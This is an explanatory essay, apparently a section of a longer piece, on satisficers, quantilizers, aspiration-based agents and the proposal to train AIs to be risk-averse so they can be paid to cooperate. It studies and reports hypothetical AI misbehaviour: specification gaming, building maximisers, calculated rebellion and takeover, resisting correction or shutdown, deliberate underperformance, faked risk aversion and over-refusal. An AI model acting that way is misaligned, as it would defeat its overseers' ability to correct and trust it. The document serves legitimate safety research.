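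Over-optimisation is partly a statistical problem. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans, and each plan's score is its true value plus a random error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The plan with the highest score will score about 46 on average, but only half of that will be true value, because choosing the highest score favours large errors as much as good plans. Maximising the score is still worthwhile in this case, since a true value of 23 is far better than the average of zero.

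Searching harder for the best plan stops helping when the estimated scores of a few plans have enormous errors, because a wide enough search will find those plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over. An agent that settled for a good score might stop searching before it found such plans, but that depends on how settling is defined.

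### Three kinds of satisficer

Discussions of satisficing machines often use an agent that makes paperclips. If its target is nine, it could satisfice in three ways:

- A capped maximiser counts any number above nine as nine, and maximises the expected value of this capped utility.
- An expectation satisficer accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine.
- A search satisficer looks at plans one at a time and takes the first adequate one, like Simon's house seller.

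These designs respond differently to a long shot. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of producing ten million paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected number is ten, so the expectation satisficer accepts the plan. The capped maximiser counts ten million paperclips as nine, so it values the plan at 0.000009 and prefers a single paperclip for certain. The search satisficer's choice depends on its definition of adequate and on the order in which it finds the plans. Simon's original rule requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, so it rejects the plan.

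The capped maximiser has a different weakness, because the cap limits how many paperclips count towards its utility but not how much certainty it seeks. Once an agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips and otherwise has none, the expected number is nine and an expectation satisficer can stop. A maximiser capped at nine values the same situation at only 8.1, and every increase in certainty raises that figure. To become more certain, it might count the paperclips over and over or prevent anyone from interfering with them.

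A cap can nevertheless remove the reason to game a measure if the target is easy to reach honestly. A comment on the post *When to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If every extra mark earns them more money, all of them have a reason to teach to the test. If they instead get a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, good teachers who care somewhat about real learning can be fairly confident of the bonus without teaching to the test, though weaker teachers still have a reason to do it.

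### Turning into a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the impossibility theorem for reward inference, argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. He had the expectation satisficer in mind, and his argument has three steps:

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Replacing a satisficer with a maximiser of the same utility function therefore cannot lower expected utility, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser.
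2. If the satisficer has found an adequate plan, it would also be adequate to become a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self.
3. For a machine that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

Armstrong concluded that designers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless something in the program reliably rules out this move.

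A satisficer whose prospects already meet its target has no reason either to change or to stay as it is. The satisficing rule treats all adequate plans alike and does not specify how to choose among them, so whether the agent changes depends on how it makes that choice.

A satisficer sometimes has a reason to become a maximiser. In an example from the discussion of Armstrong's argument, Sally the satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips and appears on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she goes home with eight paperclips or reaches the final, where she is offered nine and gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects half of eight plus half of nine, or 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten, which would raise her expected total to nine and meet her target.

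Sally does not need to become a maximiser in general, though. She only needs to decide before the toss to refuse the first offer, and to keep to that decision, as a resolute agent does when it faces a money pump. The example also sets her target at the highest expected total the game allows, where satisficing and maximising are the same. With a target of 8.5, she would not need to change. The lesson for a designer is that a demanding target can push a satisficer towards maximising, whereas a modest one only fails to prevent that change.

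The argument has less force against a capped maximiser. Suppose the choice is between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomical number. An ordinary maximiser would take the gamble. If utility is capped at nine, the gamble has an expected utility of 8.1 and the certain 20 paperclips have a utility of nine, so the capped agent would lose by handing the decision to an ordinary maximiser. The capped agent already maximises its own capped utility, so it has no need to change itself in order to do so.

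Whether a search satisficer stays mild depends on whether "build a maximiser" turns up early in its search. *Soft optimizer*, an article on agents that optimise only mildly, says that a satisficer may build a maximiser as readily as another satisficer. Its mildness is assured only if all its thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms and it builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Arbital's *Other-izing* calls a design reflectively consistent if the agent can approve of keeping it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also have no reason to leave it. An expectation satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

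An agent that can write programs or give tasks to other agents can produce a maximiser without changing its own code, so a ban on self-modification would leave most of the problem in place.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an attempt to fix this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper. The agent starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the total probability, and picks among these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that people might take.

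The safety guarantee follows from the definition. An action in the top share has its probability divided by q, and every other action gets a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever is left over, which is never more than its probability divided by q.) So for every action a,

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the utility function fails to count, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

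Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if c is unknown. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the bound would fail if all the harm lay in that action. An agent that stays within this limit maximises expected utility by raising the probabilities of the highest-utility actions to the limit and dropping the rest.

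In an invented example, a program runs a help desk and earns a point for each complaint it closes. Its base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely ways the staff might spend a day. Of these, 999 earn points spread evenly between 20 and 60. In the last, the staff close 100 complaints without reading them, which earns 100 points but does damage worth 1,000 points.

| Agent | Chance of closing complaints unread | Average score | Average damage | Score minus damage |
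|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (q = 1) | 0.1% | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.5% | 56 | 5 | 51 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 58 | 10 | 48 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 64 | 100 | −36 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

With q = 0.1, the program does almost as well on ordinary days as the best member of staff and causes exactly ten times the usual damage, which is tolerable here. With q = 0.01, leaving the staff in charge would be better. The designer has to choose q without seeing the last two columns, because a designer who knew the damage could include it in the score.

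The quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so a loophole with an absurdly high score is no more likely to be chosen than if it had barely ranked first. The softmax rule also starts from a trusted default but lacks this protection. With β = 0.1, it would earn about 51 points on ordinary days, roughly as much as a quantilizer with q = 0.5, but it would close the complaints unread 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* makes a similar objection to agents that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, because they tend to settle on a single action and nothing limits how bad it may be.

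Best-of-n sampling, a common method for language models, is close to quantilizing. The model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so choosing the best of ten has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The number of samples needed also sets a practical limit, because finding the top millionth of a distribution this way takes about a million draws.

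According to MIRI, quantilizing can also avoid the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because building one is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would build one in one case in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one in 100,000. This protection would be weaker if the base distribution were learned from people who routinely delegate work to AI agents, because delegation would no longer be rare in that distribution.

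### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness both depend on its base distribution. If people's ordinary behaviour in some task carries a 1% risk of disaster, a bound of ten times that risk still allows a risk of up to 10%. The same limit applies to good ideas, so a brilliant plan that people would think of once in a million attempts remains almost as rare. A quantilizer can perform as well as help desk staff do on a very good day, but it is unlikely to make a discovery that no one would have made.

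The proof also assumes that the hidden term is always a harm. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have unseen benefits of 100 and the other half have unseen harms of 102. On average, people lose only 1. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions and loses 102, although the simple bound would suggest a loss of at most 2. MIRI reports that Taylor had noticed this difficulty with ordinary actions that tend to turn out very well or very badly.

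In *When to use quantilization*, Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee when the average hidden loss in human demonstrations is limited. A quantilizer has the best guarantee if hidden benefits are limited but hidden harms are not. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain maximising or plain imitation does better than quantilizing, depending on the numbers. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey considers this last case the most realistic for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions can have complex effects far into the future. Quantilizing therefore suits narrower tasks, in which doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people's behaviour reveals the dangers that the score leaves out.

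Repetition weakens the guarantee further. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately, with q = 0.1 each time, can make some pairs of actions 100 times as likely as people would. After three decisions the factor is 1,000. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision, the bound of ten still holds. But harm can also come from the combination of actions. In one extreme example, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and people are equally likely to do either. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. With q = 0.5, the agent can write any program this way, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as usual.

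The example is far-fetched, but a language model also builds its output from small choices. Quantilizing each token of a 500-token answer with q = 0.5 would loosen the bound for the whole answer to a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, which gives no protection. Treating the whole answer or plan as one action restores the bound, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an algorithm for long tasks whose running time grows much more slowly, but it assumes that the costs of separate decisions are independent, which is not true in the share-trading example.

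### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, giving the agents a flawed score and judging them by a better one:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
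- In Video Pinball, the agent earned the game's own points, while the better measure took points away for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

People had played the games 901, 3,835 and 380 times. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top fraction of these attempts, ranked by the flawed score, while a plain imitator learned from all of them. Standard reinforcement-learning agents maximised the flawed score, and all three exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers.

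By the better measure, the quantilizers beat the maximisers in every game. They did less well against the imitator. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilizing outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

Video Pinball was also the only game in which the guarantee applied, since the hidden term there could only be negative. The poor result may be due to a shortage of data, as the best tenth of 380 games is only 38 games. Carey notes that the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, while the agents in the experiment only approximated one from a sample of play. For a designer who quantilizes human behaviour, a small q therefore means both a weaker guarantee and fewer examples to learn from.

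### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still has a utility function whose higher values are better. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, aims to design agents without such a function. These agents instead receive a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration. The project's website gives the example of a climate-managing system that should keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

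Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The agent has a complete model of its task, including all probabilities, and tracks one or more quantities. Its aspiration is a set of acceptable expected totals for these quantities. For instance, an order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each allows any mix of apples and oranges totalling ten, at any total price up to €10.

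The procedure is fairly simple for a single quantity. Suppose a workshop robot should make between 9 and 11 parts on average. If it starts with the small machine, its later choices can bring the expected total to anything from 0 to 8. Starting with the large machine makes the range 12 to 30.

1. The robot picks any action it likes, perhaps the small machine because it is less dangerous.
2. It slides the aspiration down until it fits what that machine can do, which gives 6 to 8.
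3. It picks a second action that errs in the other direction, here the large machine, and slides the aspiration up to 12 to 14.
4. It mixes the two so that the average falls within the original aspiration, and gives the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. Here each machine gets 50%.
5. It carries out the chosen action, sees what happens, and sets a new aspiration for the situation it is now in. It then starts again from there.

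The fifth step has to allow for chance. If the large machine jams half the time, the robot might aim for 8 parts after a jam and 18 otherwise, which averages 13. When an aspiration doesn't fit within what is still possible, the robot shrinks it. With two quantities, the ranges become areas, which the algorithm approximates with triangles. With more quantities, it uses the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. Each corner of these shapes is the expected result of one reference policy that the agent works out in advance.

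Because many plans satisfy an aspiration, the agent can use its freedom in the first step to choose safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria. One is to stay close to a default policy learned from people. Another is to avoid situations with high disordering potential, their measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open to the agent, so it would avoid, say, a control room full of switches. A third is to avoid plans whose results vary a lot.

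They advise against maximising any of these criteria, because an imperfect measure of safety is also subject to Goodhart's law. Instead, the agent should choose randomly, using a softmax rule that makes safer actions more likely. They add that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set if it overlaps with what the reference policies can achieve. The preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. But the guarantee covers only averages. The workshop robot meets its aspiration of 9 to 11 parts by aiming for 6 to 8 half of the time and 12 to 14 the other half. An agent with an aspiration about averages can thus accept a long shot, as an expectation satisficer does, unless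 it also limits the variation.

Both tests were small. In 1,000 random environments for each number of quantities d from one to eight, the search for reference policies took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. In a single run on a grid of 25 squares, the agent's final aspiration was still inside the original one. Neither test examined whether the safety criteria serve their purpose of preventing harm.

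The design still involves some maximising. When the goal concerns a single quantity, the natural reference policies are the ones that produce the most and the least of it, so the agent has to work out how to maximise the quantity before it can avoid doing so. The project also leaves Armstrong's problem unsolved. In a footnote to its introductory post, SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent might cause others to maximise something, and that a rule against this is beyond the project's present scope. According to the same post, the decision algorithm must be hard-coded and separate from the model of the world, which excludes an agent that consists of a single large neural network.

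### Thresholds for language models

SITAlign, which Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) presented in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, works with existing language models. It steers a model's output during generation without changing the model's weights. It maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and only requires another, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold.

At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates, for each token z, the helpfulness score H(z) and the harmlessness score S(z) that the finished answer would get. It then chooses z with a probability proportional to

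p₀(z) × exp([H(z) + λS(z)]/b)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability and b sets the penalty for departing from it. The weight λ implements the satisficing. In the exact solution, λ is zero if the answer would clear the threshold anyway, and otherwise just large enough to raise the expected harmlessness to the threshold. An exact calculation at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

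To justify a threshold, Chehade and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers that a harmlessness reward model had scored between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so they argue that there is no need to push the score higher. Up to a tenth of the answers above the threshold may still be harmful, so whether it is good enough depends on the use. The threshold also applies to an expected score, so a half-written answer can pass if half of its likely endings would score −2 and the other half −22, although the method checks again at the next token.

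Experiments on three tasks, using models with about seven billion parameters, compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the rewards with weights. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers were at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's with a threshold on harmlessness, and about 10% higher with a threshold on humour. In the third task, with a threshold on faithfulness to the original text, SITAlign also led on summary quality.

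MOD scored higher on the rewards that SITAlign only held to a threshold, so SITAlign gained helpfulness by giving up some harmlessness. A version of MOD with more weight on helpfulness might have made a similar trade. A threshold has the advantage of letting the weight change with the context, so a harmless question about cooking need not get a more guarded answer just because other questions are dangerous. The paper illustrates the intended effect with a question about which tools are needed to dismember a body. The model refused under both methods, but under SITAlign it also suggested consulting a funeral director or medical examiner about lawful ways to deal with human remains.

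Raising the harmlessness threshold made answers slightly more harmless at first and then had little further effect, while helpfulness fell. This supports the idea that the last few points of a safety score may not be worth the helpfulness lost to gain them. But it does not test whether satisficing protects against Goodhart's law, which Chehade and colleagues leave to future research. SITAlign stops trying to increase harmlessness once the score is adequate, but it keeps maximising helpfulness, limited only by the penalty for departing from the original model. If answers can exploit a loophole in the helpfulness score and still pass the harmlessness threshold, the method still rewards them.

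## Risk aversion and loss aversion as safeguards

An alternative to a satisficing agent is a maximiser that prefers a small, likely gain to a huge but slightly less likely one. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should train their systems to be risk-averse in this way about resources such as money and computing power. This would be a failsafe in case an AI turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

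### Paying an AI to cooperate

Suppose a misaligned AI wants to make paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the resources in the universe. If it openly pursues its goal without first escaping human control, its developers will change it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it and letting it spend the money largely as it likes. But a risk-neutral AI would demand more than half the universe, even if it were sure they would pay. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their promise, it would demand 98%.

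Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a form of risk aversion that does not change with the agent's wealth. Their main example is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income. Utility rises quickly at first and then levels off. Having $100 is worth 0.63, having $500 is worth 0.993, and owning the universe is worth no more than 1.

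Suppose the AI ends up with nothing if its rebellion fails or if people break their promise. With a 51% chance of receiving a payment x, it prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.50

So exp(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51, which means x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, a wage of roughly 10 cents a day is worth that much to it. The required amount stays the same however much a successful rebellion would bring.

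More generally, if p is the AI's estimate of its chance of payment, q its estimate of its chance of a successful rebellion, and α its coefficient of risk aversion (0.01 here), the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[p/(p − q)]

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 98% | 99% | no amount is enough |

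The payment can be small as long as the AI considers it more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly because developers may misjudge the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them. They also suggest paying every running copy of the AI, since one copy may not care about another's income.

The exact value of α matters less than one might expect. An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral for stakes of $1,000, but $3.9 million would still buy its cooperation in the 51% example. That is about $1,000 a day, which could be a reasonable wage for a machine that does extremely valuable work. If α is too high, however, the AI may prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a larger but less certain payment for cooperating. The AI in the main example would choose a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating over a 99% chance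 of getting away with stealing $10, but an AI with α = 0.1 would steal.

### Why CARA

Most risk-averse utility functions make an agent more willing to take risks as it gets richer. For example, an agent with u(x) = √x values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 if it has nothing, but at almost $50 if it already has $10,000. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the gamble at $38 in both cases. Its existing wealth w doesn't change how it ranks options, because exp(−0.01(w + x)) equals exp(−0.01w) × exp(−0.01x), so w multiplies the exponential part of every option by the same factor. An AI like this would not become more willing to rebel as its wages accumulated. Its trainers could also tell whether it had made the right choice without knowing what it owned or expected to earn.

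Because of the same property, a CARA agent values ten independent 50% chances of $100 at $380, ten times the $38 it assigns to one. If it refuses a gamble once, it will therefore refuse any number of independent repetitions. Some other risk-averse agents would accept a long series of gambles that they would refuse one at a time. Many copies of such an AI might all agree to take risks that a single copy would refuse, because each prefers the combined result.

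Thornley and MacAskill also consider rank-dependent theories, the family that includes CPT, but these leave an agent open to money pumps. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so the usual money pumps do not work on it. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that a sophisticated AI would have no obvious reason to abandon CARA preferences, even though preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise to us.

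An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible on average would have such a reason, since every extra dollar would buy more of them. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the training would change what the AI wants. An AI that values each paperclip equally, knows what money can buy and acts rationally will be risk-neutral about money. To make it consistently risk-averse, training has to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and mistaken beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance on other tasks. The failsafe depends heavily on this claim, which they present as a conjecture.

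### How CARA differs from prospect theory

An agent that follows prospect theory with the 1992 parameters is also risk-averse about likely gains, and for a small prize it can be hard to distinguish from a CARA agent. Larger prizes and losses reveal the difference. The table shows certainty equivalents, with α at 0.01:

| Gamble | CARA agent | Prospect-theory agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance to gain $100 | $38 | $37 |
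| 50% chance to gain $1 million | $69 | $374,000 |
| 50% chance to lose $100 | −$62 | −$41 |
| 50% chance to lose $1,000 | −$931 | −$408 |

The value function in prospect theory never levels off, so the guaranteed amount a prospect-theory agent would accept in place of a gamble keeps rising with the prize. To give up a 50% chance of seizing the universe, the agent would need a guaranteed share of about 37% of it. An AI with human-like risk aversion over gains would therefore be almost as hard to satisfy with a guaranteed offer as a risk-neutral one.

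The CARA agent would pay $62 to escape a 50% chance of losing $100, which is more than the expected loss of $50, but the prospect-theory agent would pay only $41. The formulas therefore suggest that a prospect-theory agent might gamble on resisting correction or shutdown if it saw them as a sure loss, though this is an inference and not an experimental finding.

Suppose that accepting correction costs an agent $100, while resisting gives it an even chance of losing nothing or $200. Like the agent that chased its losses, the prospect-theory agent considers this gamble as bad as a sure loss of $82, so it resists. The CARA agent considers it as bad as a sure loss of $143 and accepts correction. The penalty for failed resistance would have to exceed $245 to deter the prospect-theory agent and $149 to deter the CARA agent. More loss aversion would not help, because it makes both options worse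 by the same factor.

CARA alone does not make an agent accept shutdown either. If shutdown would leave the agent with nothing, and failed resistance could not leave it with less, it loses nothing by resisting. To give it a reason to cooperate, its developers have to let it keep something of value if it does, such as money it can assign to a purpose before they switch it off.

### Very powerful AIs

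The scheme fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. An AI certain of getting $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. But if it saw a 5% chance of people breaking their promise, a 96% chance of success would be enough for it to rebel, and no larger offer would deter it. Like the capped maximiser that keeps counting its paperclips, a CARA agent cares little about quantities beyond a certain point but still tries to make sure it gets what it can.

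Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs, or with the same AI earlier in training, while the AI still has to worry that an apparent opportunity is a test or that someone is watching. Developers could pay these AIs to reveal their goals, find security flaws and help align their more powerful successors. To make their promises credible, AI companies could build a record of payments, adopt honesty policies or set up a trust with a legal duty to pay. However, developers control nearly everything the AI sees, so it has a reason to doubt any evidence that they will pay.

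Some critics worry that payments would only postpone rebellion until AIs were strong enough to win. A risk-neutral AI that tried too early and failed would give people a clear warning, but relying on that warning means accepting some chance that the early attempt succeeds. A risk-averse AI could provide evidence more safely. For instance, people could give it $100 to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else. A failed takeover would probably convince more people, though, and a company that found its AI taking such deals might retrain it until it stopped.

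Rival companies, hostile governments or other AIs could also offer a risk-averse AI money. Thornley and MacAskill answer that such an AI would care more about whether an offer was credible than about its size. If it thought its developers were 51% likely to pay $394 and a rival was at most 50% likely to pay, the rival could not win it over, however much it offered. This protection depends on the AI trusting its developers more than their rivals.

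### Fear of disaster

The exponential function that makes huge gains unimportant also weighs large losses very heavily. A CARA agent with $2,000 would pay up to $619 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all, although the expected loss is a fifth of a cent. Such an agent could waste a lot on insurance, and even very unlikely threats could influence it.

An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) might refuse useful work. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI likes blue paperclips as much as it dislikes red ones. It gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If an AI were this risk-averse about human welfare, it might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore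 advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. They think CARA is better suited to AIs that follow instructions within rules, because such an AI would treat serious disobedience as the catastrophe to avoid.

An AI that fears disaster might also rebel, since controlling the world would let it prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a CARA agent cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which a successful rebellion would prevent and a payment would let the AI make less severe. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. If cooperating has a 51% chance of earning the payment, it leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a milder one. If the AI can use $394 to undo part of the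 harm, it counts the milder catastrophe as about 1/51 as bad as the full one, so cooperating is slightly better.

The same reasoning limits which instructions the AI will refuse. If the AI is 90% sure that it could receive and spend its payment during a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. At 50%, the limit is a factor of two. This limit may be too strict when the original risk is tiny, because even a safe instruction could multiply that risk by a thousand. The argument also assumes that money would help in a catastrophe, which is false if the catastrophe destroys the AI or everything it could buy.

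An AI that cares about long-run results might also rebel to make the future more predictable. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this motive barely raises the payment needed for the AI to cooperate. If a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18, however unpredictable the future would be without a takeover. The calculation assumes that the same random influences affect the AI whether it cooperates or rebels and fails.

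### Whether a cautious AI would be useful

An AI can be risk-averse about its own money without being risk-averse about a client's. Hedge funds do something similar with traders, structuring their bonuses to reward risks that suit the fund. If the AI has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the right bonuses are easy to calculate. A client who wants the AI to maximise expected profit could pay it $36 for reaching 30% of the highest possible profit, $92 for 60% and $230 for 90%. If the AI starts with nothing, these payments raise its utility by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Its gain in utility is then proportional to the profit, so it is risk-neutral about profit.

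Payment could even make a misaligned AI more useful, by giving it a reason not to underperform deliberately. Suppose a piece of safety research would reduce the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe to do the work properly, while the CARA agent would do it for about $2.

Critics object that developers can buy only work whose quality they can judge, and that safety research is especially hard to judge. An AI might collect payment for a plan that only looked good. Thornley and MacAskill propose random audits, criticism by other AIs, and bonuses paid once people can evaluate the work. If evaluation takes five years and the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, the payment in the 51% example rises to about $633. Deferred bonuses seem the best of these proposals, but they work only if the AI expects that people will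 still be in control and able to recognise good work when the bonus is due.

It is also uncertain whether training can keep an AI's caution confined to its own money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. This caution persisted under prompts meant to counter it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts. If training that isn't about money can have this effect, risk aversion that is trained deliberately could easily spread to decisions that call for boldness.

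### Training for risk aversion

Researchers already use a different kind of risk aversion in training language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a model to improve its worst results instead of its average reward, to prevent rare but harmful answers. The paper's own method lets users choose how cautious the model is each time they run it. This caution applies to the score that trainers give an answer, so a model trained this way need not have any particular attitude to gaining or losing money.

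Developers could try to make an AI risk-averse in resources by describing the attitude in its training documents, or by training it on its answers to hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest offering it real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and letting it spend its winnings. They favour real gambles because a capable AI might recognise fake offers.

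Their most ambitious method, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, pays the AI during ordinary training. The trainer sets each payment so that the AI's utility from money rises in proportion to its reward. If each success should add 0.3 to its utility, the AI receives $36 for the first, a further $56 for the second and a further $139 for the third. Any policy that increases the expected reward also increases the AI's expected utility from money, so the usual training should make it both more capable and risk-averse. The method has no effect if the total reward can take only two values, because every agent then maximises the chance of the higher one.

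The method also doesn't rule out unintended attitudes, because an AI that cares only about reward and ignores the money will behave the same way during training as one with the intended attitude. A misaligned AI might also fake risk aversion until its developers released it. Thornley and MacAskill think AIs are less likely to fake risk aversion than other training goals, because it is simple and AIs may learn it before they are able to scheme. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to choose cautiously after a single pass through 32 examples. The experiment does not show whether this caution would persist given a real opportunity to seize power.

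### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers cannot safely or affordably offer an AI the world, so they have to train it with small sums and hope that the lesson carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a test of this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices at much higher stakes. One option, labelled "cooperate" in the analysis, offered a better chance of a smaller prize. The prizes in the final test were so large that the researchers told the model to treat them as amounts of resources, since no economy could contain that much money. The table shows how often the model chose to cooperate in that test:

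| Training method | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some exactly tied options | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. They also trained a reward model that scored risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious reasoning 99.6% of the time, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

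The training thus generalized across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider the result consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and its choices are independent, it has only a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The choices were also hypothetical, with stated probabilities. An AI considering rebellion would have to estimate its own chances of success, and it might behave differently if it believed the choice was real.

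The questions with large sums are also a weak test of whether a model has learned the right degree of caution. In one of them, the chance of losing $70,000 is 14% with the first option and 22% with the second. The correct answer is the first, although its expected value is about $14,000 and the second's is about $679,000. At such stakes, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 in effect avoids the option with the greater chance of the worst outcome, and a model could follow that rule without learning anything about the exponential utility curve.

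### Describing a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote 12 versions of a constitution, a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the CARA formula with α = 0.01 in each. A teacher copy of the model had the constitution in its prompt. A student copy answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the constitution, and training moved its answers towards the teacher's. None of the training questions used the test's format of a menu with numerical odds.

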